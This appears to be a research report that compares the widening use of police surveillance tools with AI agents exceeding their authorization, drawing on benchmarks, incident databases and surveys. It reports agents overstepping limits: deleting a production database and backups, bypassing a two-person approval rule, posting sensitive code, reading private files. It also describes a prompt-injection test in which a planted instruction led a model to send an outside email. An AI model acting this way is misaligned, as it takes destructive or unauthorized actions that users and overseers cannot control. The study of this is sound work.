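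In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose an error in some code and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, which exceeds its authorization. Another AI model reads the full record of the run and judges separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it stayed within its authorization. A person who checked 100 of the model's judgments on authorization agreed with 97.

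The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the harm involved or the kind of pressure on the agent. They identified 14 kinds of pressure, including vague instructions, an outdated instruction, and a shortcut around the approved route. Another is so much material that the agent loses an early detail about what it may do, which is roughly what happened to Yue.

The agent could finish every task without exceeding its authorization, but nothing blocked the forbidden action. A simulated user replied only if the agent contacted it, and refused any proposal outside the authorized scope. Zhang and colleagues ran all 286 tasks with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

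### One run in five

Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. The rate was about the same in runs that completed the task, so completing a task does not show that the agent followed its instructions.

| First group | Rate | Second group | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
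| Asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | Did not ask | 21.6% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% | Malicious instruction planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Forbidden action would do direct harm | 17.9% | Forbidden action would do no direct harm | 20.8% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, and sometimes it gave an agent more time to act outside its task. In one task, a user asked for a quarterly target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash, set to high reasoning effort, searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps without finishing.

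Agents that asked exceeded their authorization less often, but this is an association and may not mean that asking prevents overreach. Some tasks may have had more obvious limits, which would make an agent more likely both to ask and to stay within them. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area, but not for each task. The simulated user also answered correctly every time, yet agents that asked still exceeded their authorization in one run in seven. Real users are less dependable, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed.

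The planted instructions involve an attacker, so an agent that obeys one is not expanding its own scope. They appeared in 118 of the 286 tasks. Excluding those tasks would probably raise the overall rate of overreach, because ordinary pressure led to more overreach than planted instructions did in the matched tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one applies only to tasks like theirs, each of which they built around a known way of going wrong. Most everyday requests contain no such trap, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. However, the judge counted only the forbidden actions listed in the contract, so it would have missed any others. Runs also stopped after about five minutes or 35 turns, so they are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it works for hours or keeps its access for weeks.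 The researchers did not test OpenClaw.

### Judging an action and taking it

An agent might exceed its authorization because it can't tell where the limit is, or because it can tell but doesn't stop to check. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared these two causes by giving ten models the same situations in two forms. In the first, the model saw a proposed action and chose whether to take it, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In the second, the model had to carry out the task with simulated tools.

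All ten models stopped to ask less often when they were doing the work than when they were quizzed about permission. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A company that only quizzes its model will therefore overestimate how often it checks with users. Pochampally also gave three models explicit written rules, and they scored at least 97% on following them, so these models evidently can apply a limit when someone states it clearly.

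People don't always agree on the limits of an agent's authority. Three computer science students labeled the scenarios, some of which came in pairs that differed only in whether the user had requested the action. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting, and the user has asked the agent either to move it or only to review the calendar for conflicts. When the user had not requested the action, the rate at which the models would take it fell by at least 78 percentage points, while the students' votes in favor fell by only 28 points, from 81% to 53%.

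The students thus tolerated a good deal of initiative that the models, at least when judging, treated as off limits. Some users may likewise welcome some of the behavior that AuthorizationBench counts as overreach. This objection applies less to its original 44 cases, because each came from a source that treated the action as exceeding the agent's authorization. Three students are also too few to represent users in general.

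### Removing the statement of scope

If models follow explicit limits well, leaving the limits out should make overreach more common. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with Overeager-Gen, a system that generates harmless coding tasks containing opportunities to do too much. In one task, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Claude Code deleted all five, though only two were obvious trash and one was an old file with the only copy of the passwords to a live database.

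The researchers prepared 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating what the user had authorized. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai, exceeded the authorized scope in none of the tasks with the passage and in 13 (17.1%) without it. Removing the passage raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with a third model, MiniMax-M2.7.

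Qu and colleagues saw this primarily as a problem with testing. A benchmark that spells out the scope in every task measures whether an agent can follow a list, but real users seldom provide one. The result suggests that users benefit from adding a sentence about what the agent may touch. Yang, Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tested coding agents' automatic checkers.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Qu and colleagues selected the 76 tasks by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. When they repeated the MiniMax test without the passage, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. They then generated 500 tasks in which the wording, files and other features varied along with the statement of scope. With GLM-4.6, the rates for tasks with and without an explicit statement of scope differed by only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily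 be chance. The automatic judge also flagged too many runs. In a sample of 50, human reviewers agreed with 19 of the 25 it flagged.

Qu and colleagues also ran the agents with permission checks disabled, so their figures apply more to Claude Code's bypass mode than to its auto mode. The figures don't reliably show what the average user experiences, although many sessions start in bypass mode.

The software around the model made a large difference. On the 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the scope in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent that is more likely to ask before continuing. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested 20 combinations of agent and model. In that study, however, OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate, 57.2%. The ranking of the products evidently depends on the tasks and the model.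 Both studies suggest that testing a model alone is not enough to predict how an agent built on it will behave.

SNARE found overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, almost the same rate as in AuthorizationBench. The match is a coincidence. SNARE's software learned which tasks most often produced overreach and ran more of those, after adding small nudges to each one. This method is good for finding failures, but the resulting percentage partly measures how well the search worked.

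These models are also getting old. Zhang and colleagues tested Sonnet 5, the successor to Sonnet 4.6, and newer models have come out since. The newer generation tested in AuthorizationBench still regularly exceeded its authorization, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing their violation rates can't show whether agents have improved.

### Required, granted and reachable authority

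An agent that follows every instruction can still hold more access than it needs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure this excess at each step of a task. They distinguish three kinds of authority:

- **Required authority** is the smallest set of permissions that the current step needs.
- **Granted authority** is what somebody has explicitly given the agent.
- **Reachable authority** is what the agent could use at that moment, through any password, access token or session that still works.

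An agent's credentials can let it do more than anyone intended to authorize. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent doing routine work for a company called PocketOS. It used an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed deletion of live data. The agent deleted the company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds.

Yu and colleagues measure unnecessary exposure by counting the reachable permissions that each step doesn't require, then adding up the counts. If Aₜ is the reachable set at step t and Pₜ is the required set, the total is Σ |Aₜ − Pₜ|. In their simplest example, an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message, and each of these three steps needs one permission.

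| How permissions work | Step 1: read | Step 2: configure | Step 3: send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All granted at the start | 2 (configure, send) | 2 (read, send) | 2 (read, configure) | 6 |
| Granted when needed, then kept | 0 | 1 (read) | 2 (read, configure) | 3 |
| Granted when needed, then expire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the total of 6 in the first row, three units come from permissions that the agent received too early, such as the ability to send a message while it was still reading the file, and three come from permissions that it kept too long. Granting each permission only when needed removes the first three units but not the other three. In both arrangements, all three permissions remain usable after the task is over, so they have become standing permissions. An office that approves each request carefully but never cancels a permission would end up in the second row.

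An agent's excess access grows quickly with the length of its task. If each of n steps needs a different permission, the unneeded permissions held at each step add up to n(n − 1) when all are granted at the start, and half that when each is granted as needed and then kept. For a 20-step task, the totals are 380 and 190. Real tasks often use the same permission repeatedly, which slows the growth.

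Yu and colleagues applied the method to 12 workflows of their own, each with four to seven steps. Excess access averaged 26 when permissions were granted at the start, 13 when grants accumulated and 0 when they expired. An agent with every permission in its field, needed or not, averaged 117. These results follow from the construction of the workflows, and anyone could calculate them without running an agent. The zero is guaranteed because the researchers told the system which permission each step needed. The exercise shows that the measure works as intended, but not how much excess access real agents have.

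They also ran one live test, which consisted of 24 runs of a simulated email task with one small model, Qwen2 7B. In half the runs, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address, and the model tried to do so every time. The message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send was still active and in none of the three where it had expired. Repeating the test produced the same sequence of actions each time, so the runs provide only about one observation for each arrangement.

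An attacker triggered the extra message in that test, but a leftover permission would also let an agent send one by mistake without an attacker. Exposure measures the opportunity for misuse, like that of a suspended officer whose login still works, and most such opportunities may never lead to misuse. Expiring permissions are an obvious remedy, though a real system would have to determine on its own which permissions each step needs.

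### Incident reports and complaints

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 sorted reported failures of agents in actual use. Wang and colleagues divided 695 incidents into 12 overlapping types. The most common, with 261 incidents, was boundary violation, in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked.

Of the 261 incidents, 170 involved a person at each step, as when an MIT student asked an image generator to make her photograph look more professional and it lightened her skin. The other 91 involved agents that took the lead. About 38% of incidents in each group were boundary violations, so the difference lay in what the agent could do. A user can reject a generated picture, but an agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and then could not restore the person's place.

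Another type, "overextension of delegated authority", covers access that lasts longer or extends further than its purpose requires. Wang and colleagues counted 44 incidents, and agents played the leading role in 28 of them. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited the elevated access that came with the role of the engineer it was working for, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

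Stopping an agent was often difficult. In 60 incidents, someone could see the problem but had no real chance to prevent its effect, and the agent was in the lead in 54 of these. In 42 incidents, including Yue's, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed.

These counts leave out failures that never became public, and the researchers' search of the two incident repositories also missed some public ones. In a random sample of 280 entries that the search had passed over, 23 were relevant. At that rate, the study left out roughly 230 more incidents in the repositories.

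Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at complaints that seldom make the news. They collected 163,487 posts about agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. It found 4,367 such posts, with 6,623 separate failures. The types that bear most directly on scope were:

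| What the agent did | Failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Worked on things outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Acted outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Gave other agents too much work or access | 42 | 0.6% |

The first row includes instructions that had nothing to do with scope. The other five rows total 956 failures, or about 14%. The most common complaint, with 1,017 failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Another 81 failures involved agents that asked for permission too often, compared with 276 involving agents that didn't ask. Developers in other studies found constant prompts tiresome, but people may not bother to post about such a small annoyance.

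These figures can't be converted into failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the users had delegated. The posts are probably unrepresentative, since people post about experiences that are unusual, costly or infuriating, and most of the communities were popular with programmers. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human reviewers identified in a sample. The change over time is a little more informative. The share of failures in which an agent departed from its instructions or plan fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but the share could also have fallen because people complained more about other problems, and complaints about wasted time and money did rise.

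Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users to see whether the complaints matched what people encountered. The ranking of failures on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants said they had experienced each one. Participants' memory was also a poor guide, since only about half could describe a specific failure before the researchers showed them examples.

Participants also expected the most serious failures, including consequential actions without permission and the bypassing of security controls, to be the hardest to notice. Incident databases and complaints may therefore miss many of the most serious cases. Yue could see her emails disappearing, but users can't report that an agent has disabled a security check if they don't know it happened. Five of the 17 participants who considered that type of failure said it had happened to them.

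## What drives the widening, in police departments and in AI agents

Seven causes of widening recur in the police cases, and several also affect AI agents. The causes overlap, and no study has measured how much each contributes. Each requires a person, or sometimes an agent, to take the step that widens the scope, and none explains every case well.

### The low cost of one more use

Buying a system takes money and usually approval. Once police have it, another search or flight costs very little, so they can use it for purposes that would never have justified buying it.

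In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, the law professor Crump (2016) describes how a face recognition tool spread among police in the San Diego region. In 2007 the US Justice Department gave a regional police data agency $418,000 for what became the tool. Patrol officers photographed people, and software compared the pictures with local booking photos. The tool ran on devices that police had obtained for counterterrorism liaison officers. By 2013 police were using 178 tablets, and officers without one emailed photos to colleagues who had one. By February 2015 the tool had about 800 registered users in 28 agencies.

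Federal grants make the first use cheap as well. Two Homeland Security programs alone awarded $18.3 billion between 2003 and 2014. Crump argues that such money lets police acquire equipment before their elected representatives understand what it is. Equipment bought to fight terrorism then spreads to routine policing because it is useful for both. San Diego's grant was for ordinary police work from the start, so it is not an example of that spread.

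Design and rules can limit how a system is used, even when using it more would take little effort. *From banal surveillance to function creep* (Pereira and Raetzsch, 2022) compared license plate readers in Danish parking, environmental zones and policing. It found that police had widened their mass collection of data, while customized design and regulation prevented this in the environmental zones. San Diego restricted its tool in 2015, even as the number of users grew. Officers could then use it only on detained people who lacked credible identification, or on people who could not identify themselves.

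### Suppliers' features and defaults

Police can buy only what suppliers offer. Joh (2017), in *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing*, argues that if a dominant supplier designs a product before police departments write rules for it, the design becomes the policy. Her main example is Taser (now Axon), which had about three-quarters of the American body-camera market at the time.

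In 2016 police in Charlotte, North Carolina, shot and killed Keith Lamont Scott. One officer's camera had automatically saved the 30 seconds before he pressed record, but without sound, so the video could not confirm what police said to Scott before they fired. The officer had turned the camera on late, against department policy, but a camera designed to save sound from those 30 seconds would have captured it anyway.

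Suppliers can also profit from wider use. Birmingham, Alabama, paid about $180,000 for Taser cameras, but its five-year contract, including data storage and management, cost $889,000. In February 2017 Taser bought two companies whose software analyzes stored video. Joh points out that such software gives police a reason to keep video longer.

Suppliers can also limit use. Taser's chief executive expected the company's cameras to include facial recognition, and Joh thought this would settle the matter before police or legislatures could decide. But the company, now called Axon, held off field testing until December 2025. Draft One also came with a strict default, which Boulder's police chose to remove. Flock's nationwide sharing option and Anthropic's change of default fit Joh's argument better.

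### Sharing between organizations

Sharing adds users who have their own purposes and don't answer to whoever approved the system. The Washington plate-reader logs are the best evidence of this. Denmark's DNA database is an earlier example. Parliament intended it for Danish investigations, but by 2004 it held perhaps a couple of hundred profiles from unsolved crimes abroad, according to a police official quoted by Bøge and Lauritsen. One exchange of profiles had helped connect a Danish man to a murder in Norway.

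The Prüm network for linking the EU's DNA databases fits this explanation poorly. It was due in August 2011 but still worked only partially five years later, because the software was incompatible and some governments could not win a majority to change their laws. American plate readers did not have the software problem because thousands of departments had bought the same supplier's product. Sharing probably widens scope fastest when systems are already compatible and one person can switch it on.

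### Emergencies and visible successes

A dramatic success shows that a new use works, while searches that find nothing attract no attention. After the Bornholm police caught a prolific burglar, most Danish districts copied their method, and some adapted it. Copenhagen police collected cigarette butts and bottles during raids on hash markets, hoping to link dealers to the stalls they had abandoned.

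Successes also helped justify Danish plate readers. When parliament debated buying more cameras in 2018, the justice minister described a gang shooting in which police knew only that the culprits had left in a Mercedes convertible with a white roof. Officers found it by going through about 2,000 cars that had passed one camera. Christensen (2022), in *Automatisk Nummerpladegenkendelse (ANPG)*, points out that police had not known the plate number, so the stored photographs solved the case. The example therefore supported keeping an archive of everybody's cars, a different function from checking plates against a list. In December 2020 parliament set aside almost 17 million kroner for the police, partly to expand use of the readers.

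Emergency use of a police tool does not always lead to wider use. Dallas police used a robot to kill a suspect in 2016, but this did not become routine there. In New Orleans, neither the Bourbon Street attack nor the jail escape led the council to authorize live facial recognition. *Police surveillance is not just for emergencies, no matter what they say* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, makes too strong a claim when it argues that once police may use a surveillance tool in emergencies, wider use is "only a matter of time".

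### Vague purposes

If a rule states a broad purpose, police can expand a system without breaking the rule. At first glance, Danish plate readers seem to have moved from border control to general policing. The Copenhagen Post's *Automatic number plate readers a success* (2014) reports that during a trial in 2012 and 2013, police scanned more than 80,000 vehicles in border areas and elsewhere, and stopped several stolen luxury cars at Padborg on the German border. The Justice Ministry told parliament that the readers could reveal patterns among criminals who drove in and out of the country with stolen goods.

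The public example had been thieves at the border, but the rules that took effect in January 2016 gave the purpose simply as "police tasks", which include preventing and prosecuting crime of any kind. The permanent program therefore covered general policing from the beginning.

The rules on storage were just as loose. The Copenhagen Post's *Danish police allowed to scan thousands of licence plates* (2016) reported that police would keep scans for up to 24 hours, or up to 30 days in special cases. The longer period applied to data from a "targeted police effort", which had to be limited in time and place but was not otherwise defined. Christensen learned through a records request that the cameras made about 52 million scans in 30 days in late 2019, of which 0.8% matched a list of wanted plates. Of the 51.6 million that didn't match, police deleted only 6,895 after 24 hours and kept the other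 99.99% for the 30 days allowed in special cases.

The evidence from AI agents is more direct. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues made requests less vague, automatic checkers missed far fewer of the agents' unauthorized actions. But precise wording was not enough in New Orleans, where live alerts continued for two years despite a detailed ordinance.

### Secrecy and obscurity

People cannot refuse a use they don't know about. Baltimore's non-disclosure agreement with the FBI kept cell-site simulators hidden from judges, and Joh traces such agreements to the manufacturer, Harris. In 2010 Harris asked the Federal Communications Commission to keep information about the devices confidential, citing competitors and criminals. At Harris's request, the commission required local police to coordinate with the FBI before acquiring them. In 2014 police in Tallahassee, Florida, admitted to a judge that they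 had used simulators at least 200 times without getting a warrant or telling the courts. Joh holds Harris most responsible for delaying court review, but this probably understates the FBI's part.

Officials can also miss a program that nobody is hiding. In Oakland, city staff kept the council informed about a center that would combine the city's surveillance feeds, but Crump found that council members took years to understand what they had been told. In San Diego, a member of the board that oversaw the city's face recognition program complained that the program was "buried in the budgets".

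Police programs can also expand without secrecy. Chula Vista expanded its drone program while publishing a map of each flight, and British police have openly expanded their use of live facial recognition.

### Fatigue with checking

Most checks find nothing wrong, so people gradually pay less attention to them. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's experiment, in which testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. According to Hyrax, a company blog, the classifier's block rate stayed flat. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

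Fatigue explains less about the police. California's auditor found that four agencies had never audited their officers' plate searches, so fatigue from repeated checking cannot explain the lack of audits there. Fatigue also does not affect every decision by AI users, who often reject the plans that Claude Code shows them.

### Whether the systems earned more trust

Scope might also widen because a system works well and people rightly rely on it more. Genetec, the supplier of Denmark's plate readers, takes this view. Its *ANPR has met the Police's expectations* describes results so positive that police wanted more cameras than the 72 they had installed. A police adviser told the trade publication asmag that the initially skeptical public had become more positive.

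Pereira and Raetzsch, who interviewed people involved with the systems, describe the police expansion as having "little public oversight and questionable efficacy". They call plate reading "banal surveillance" because it attracts so little notice that people come to accept it. Growing acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the systems have earned trust, since habit could also produce it.

Better evidence of earned trust would be a recorded decision to expand the scope, a benefit measured beforehand, and a willingness to narrow the scope again if results were bad. Zhang proposes a strict version for AI agents, in which the user sets a fixed limit on what the agent may affect. Within that limit, the agent's authority can shrink at any time but can grow only when specified evidence supports it.

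Few of the expansions come close to that standard.

| Expansion | Recorded decision | Measured benefit | Readiness to narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish DNA database, 2005 | Yes, a law | Yes, but only afterward | No sign; the government proposed more uses in 2025 |
| Danish plate readers | Yes, rules and later funding | Hits and solved cases, without a comparison | No sign |
| Live face alerts in New Orleans | No | Claimed arrests only | A pause that left tips running |
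| Draft One in Boulder | Yes, a policy | The chief's estimate of time saved | No sign |
| Auto mode as Claude Code's default | Yes, by Anthropic | Yes, by Anthropic beforehand | Users can switch back, and repeated blocks bring back prompts |

Anthropic's change is the most plausible case of earned trust, although the company tested its own product and an independent test was less favorable. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests. That figure measures output rather than safety, and the most productive developers may have been the most likely to adopt auto mode.

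It also matters whether the use that expanded was the one measured. The Mesa trial measured stolen-car alerts, but the use of plate readers in the United States later expanded mainly through storing and sharing data, which looks more like drift than earned trust.

Evidence is mixed on whether individual users give AI agents more freedom because the agents have earned their trust. Anthropic's employees intervened less as the agent succeeded more often on their hardest tasks, which is consistent with earned trust. But developers who had heard of security incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure and fatigue, as well as trust, affected how closely people monitored an agent.

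Trust probably explains part of the widening, and a loss of trust can reverse it, as when many cities dropped Flock in 2026. But trust is a poor general explanation, because police and users often expanded a system's scope before anyone had tested the new use.

### Where AI agents differ

Low marginal cost, defaults and fatigue help widen the scope of both police technology and AI agents. Secrecy seems to matter less for agents because users can often see what an agent did, though few keep or check a log.

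The clearest difference is that an agent can widen its own scope. It can find a working password and use it, whereas a plate reader cannot decide to search another state's cameras. In most of the incidents that Wang and colleagues classed as overextended authority, agents used earlier access or authority for new activities. The rest involved less autonomous systems, which usually disclosed material that the user's permission did not cover.

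Agents also lack some of the restraints on employees. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that employees may hold back from something they are able and formally allowed to do because it would be inappropriate or need someone else's approval. Employees also have careers and reputations to protect. The officers who tracked their former partners did so despite these restraints, but a department can at least fire an officer, which warns the others.

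An AI agent's user is often its only overseer, whereas a police officer has supervisors and may have to answer to an auditor or a court. A developer who approves an agent's actions usually also wants the work done quickly. Developers have reason to be careful when their own files are at risk, but less reason when a mistake would mostly harm other people.

Changes also happen faster with AI agents. Denmark took more than four years to go from the first burglary samples to a new law. Auto mode became a default less than five months after Anthropic previewed it in March 2026. Users can change their own settings even faster, so an annual review could miss several changes in what an agent is allowed to do.

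In principle, software permissions are easier to control than police discretion. An administrator can revoke an access token and stop its use immediately, whereas Evanston had to cover cameras that Flock had reinstalled. But many limits on agents are less exact than a revoked token. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes some systems that check each action with ordinary code, some that use AI reviewers whose answers can vary, and some that only rely on the agent to comply.

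Even exact enforcement applies only the rule somebody wrote. For example, PocketOS's token worked as configured when the agent used it to delete the company's database. People can also change the rule. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to trace the people behind anonymous agents in China, warns that authorities might begin with serious crimes and later trace people over minor infractions or civil disputes. Technical limits would not prevent this if the law expanded to allow it.

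### Which police lessons carry over

The lesson about defaults carries over best, and it has some experimental support. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a permission system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a boundary, such as one folder, instead of to everything a tool could do. The 16 participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with ordinary prompts. The study is small, but it suggests that permissions can be convenient to grant without being broad.

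Specific purposes and expiry dates should also carry over to agents. Police departments have left old accounts open, and agents can have leftover permissions of the kind that Yu and colleagues measured. But expiry may be easier to apply to agents, because software can close their access automatically when a task ends.

Case-by-case approval carries over only partly from policing to AI agents. A judge can take time over a warrant, but a developer may face hundreds of approval prompts in one session, and some turn them off for that reason, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. It makes more sense to reserve human approval for rare actions that would be hard to undo.

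Public votes and yearly reports don't suit a programmer working alone, who has no council to consult and can change a setting immediately. Companies could come closer to the police model by having someone other than the agent's user set its maximum permissions. The person who benefits from wider scope would then no longer be the one who grants it, but the agent could still misuse access it already has.

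## How often written policy constrained practice

The existence of a written policy was poor evidence that practice stayed within it. Many policies were too vague to break, and in other cases nobody had compared the policy with what people did. Most of the police audits that compared use with a specific rule found breaches, though Austin's plate reader trial is the clearest exception. Nobody can say what share of police departments or AI agents stay within their written limits, because the audits count different things and auditors often look where they expect trouble.

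### New York's published policies

The POST Act requires New York's police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, and requires the city's inspector general for the police to audit every year whether officers follow those policies. The inspector general has issued four reports under the law since 2022, and none was a full audit.

New York City police published 36 policies on their surveillance tools in April 2021. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report Assessing* (2022), the police had "largely complied" with their duty to publish. But the inspector general could not audit how officers used the tools, because most of the policies were too general to test. Many did not specify which agencies could receive the data or how long police would keep it. The section on rules of use had the same wording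 in 83% of the policies, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*.

Police had also grouped several tools under one policy, arguing that tools with similar functions did not need separate ones. The inspector general disagreed and later returned to the issue. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (New York City Department of Investigation, May 2024) examined five tools that police introduced in 2023: a robot dog called Digidog, a security robot, a device that attaches GPS trackers to moving cars, a fingerprint app, and an app that displays police data about the place a phone's camera is pointing at. Police wrote no new policy for any of them. The inspector general accepted that four could be covered by additions to existing policies, but found that Digidog needed its own policy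 because police had covered it under the one for "situational awareness cameras". The policies for all five tools lacked some of the information that the law requires.

The next report, in December 2024, covered drones. The inspector general found the policy on thermal cameras sufficient and the main drone policy inaccurate, but could not assess the flights because police had supplied only one bureau's records.

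The fourth report, released on November 17, 2026, examined facial recognition. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says the inspector general again found that police largely complied with the POST Act, but identified gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that the department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. Investigators also broke department policy by searching with photos of well-known people as stand-ins. CaraComp sells face comparison software and took the figures second-hand from the news site Patch. A missing review doesn't show that the search was improper.

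In these reports, "largely complied" means only that police published the documents the law requires. A department can do that while its officers ignore the contents, or it can publish documents so general that officers could hardly violate them.

The inspector general has nevertheless come closer to measuring practice. Vague policies prevented an audit of use in 2022, and missing records prevented one in 2024. The 2026 report apparently compared a large number of searches with the department's procedures. Some of the rules on facial recognition are specific enough for an auditor to check a search against them. The Legal Aid Society (2025) quoted one in an August complaint that bans comparing a suspect's photo with images outside the police photo repository without approval.

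A complete audit is unlikely. Jocelyn Strauber, who then headed the Department of Investigation, told the city council in 2025 that checking three dozen policies covering more than 80 technologies every year was "not feasible". Each report instead covers the tools of greatest public concern (Strauber, 2025, *Testimony of DOI Commissioner Jocelyn E. Strauber on the POST Act*). The police had also rejected a recommendation to add ways of tracking and monitoring use to the policies. The city amended the POST Act later that year, and the NYPD revised its drone policy in February 2026 to comply.

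The inspector general's list of reports for 2025 contains no POST Act assessment. It includes a follow-up on the police database of alleged gang members, which found that the policy needed revision to define more clearly how police add, renew and remove entries, and what evidence an entry requires. Police accepted all 13 new recommendations, including quarterly internal audits, according to the New York City Department of Investigation.

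### Where use stayed within the rules

Austin provides the best evidence of a policy that worked, because the city auditor checked the police department's own audits. This is more convincing than a department's assurance that nothing went wrong, but it covers only one department during a trial that the council was watching closely.

Reviews in McDonough, Georgia, and Surprise, Arizona, cleared the officers involved. These reviews are useful because they began with a suspicion or an unusual record, where misuse should be easiest to find, although McDonough's police were judging their own colleagues.

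The original Danish ban on registering burglars in the DNA database also seems to have worked. It covered one identifiable act, so an officer could hardly break it through misunderstanding.

AI models also did well with explicit limits in DelegationBench and the Overeager-Gen experiment, though both were short tests.

The limit was specific in most of these cases, but there are too few cases to show that specific wording caused the compliance, and a detailed ordinance did not stop the police in New Orleans.

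### How often AI agents have a written limit

Written policy can't constrain an agent if no one has written down the limits. Many coding projects include configuration files that tell an agent how to behave and can list the tools it may use. For *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) searched 10,008 public GitHub projects and found 6,145 such files. Only 31 of them (0.5%) explicitly declared the agent's permissions.

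For comparison, Madatha looked at files that control automated jobs on GitHub, such as running tests after each change. Of 24,436 of these files, 8,158 (33%) declared permissions. This suggests that programmers can write limits for automated software but rarely do so for agents. Some of the gap may close as habits develop, because the agent files were much newer, with a median age of four months against 17 months. But the agent files also changed less often for their age, and 58% had never been edited.

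The figure of 31 is uncertain. Madatha calls it indicative because the program that searched for permissions was fragile. One passage in the paper also describes removing six false matches from 19, which would leave 13, not 31. Madatha may also have an interest in a low count, since the paper presents a tool that adds the missing controls. But even if the program had missed nine out of ten declarations, the true share would still be only about 5%.

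A bigger problem is that the program looked for formal lists of permitted tools, so it would probably have missed a sentence telling the agent to leave a certain folder alone. A search of public projects would also miss any limits that users set in private settings or by running the agent in a sandbox. The study therefore shows that shared, formal limits were rare, but it does not show that 99.5% of agents had no limits.

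A declared limit may also have no effect. Madatha reports that Claude Code rejects the use of tools outside the declared list, while several other products, including Codex and Windsurf, did little or nothing to enforce permissions written in these files.

### What companies report about their agents

Several surveys in the autumn of 2026 asked companies about agents at work. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reported on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates compiled for Cequence Security. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of companies. About 29% of companies reported a measurable effect on the organization, and 35.6% had caught a near miss before any material harm. Those two figures add up to about 65%, so near misses may account for more than half of the 65%.

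The 65% figure is the share of companies that had at least one incident, not the share of actions that went out of scope. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of going out of scope. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 65% figure is therefore compatible with agents that almost always stay within their limits and with agents that often exceed them. The survey would need to report how many tasks the agents did for readers to tell which is the case.

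The security governance firm Syskit surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at organizations with at least 500 employees (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). Only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions before deploying AI tools. The other 57% includes organizations that had done a partial review. Nine percent let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it.

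*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports the survey that comes closest to measuring how scope changes over time. Of the 1,100 decision-makers surveyed, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. This expansion was mostly deliberate, but about a quarter said an agent had started an action nobody had approved.

Three of the surveys asked both how confident people were and what they had in place.

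| Survey | What respondents were confident about | What they had or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence, 202 people | Agents have no more access than they need: 94% at least somewhat confident | Give agents only the access they need: 33% |
| Syskit, 327 people | Can see which agents are active and what they can reach: 91% | Formal policy on what agents may access: 22% |
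| Survey reported by Zorz, 1,100 people | Can see how AI systems access data and systems: 84% | Can see and audit every action by an agent: 49% |

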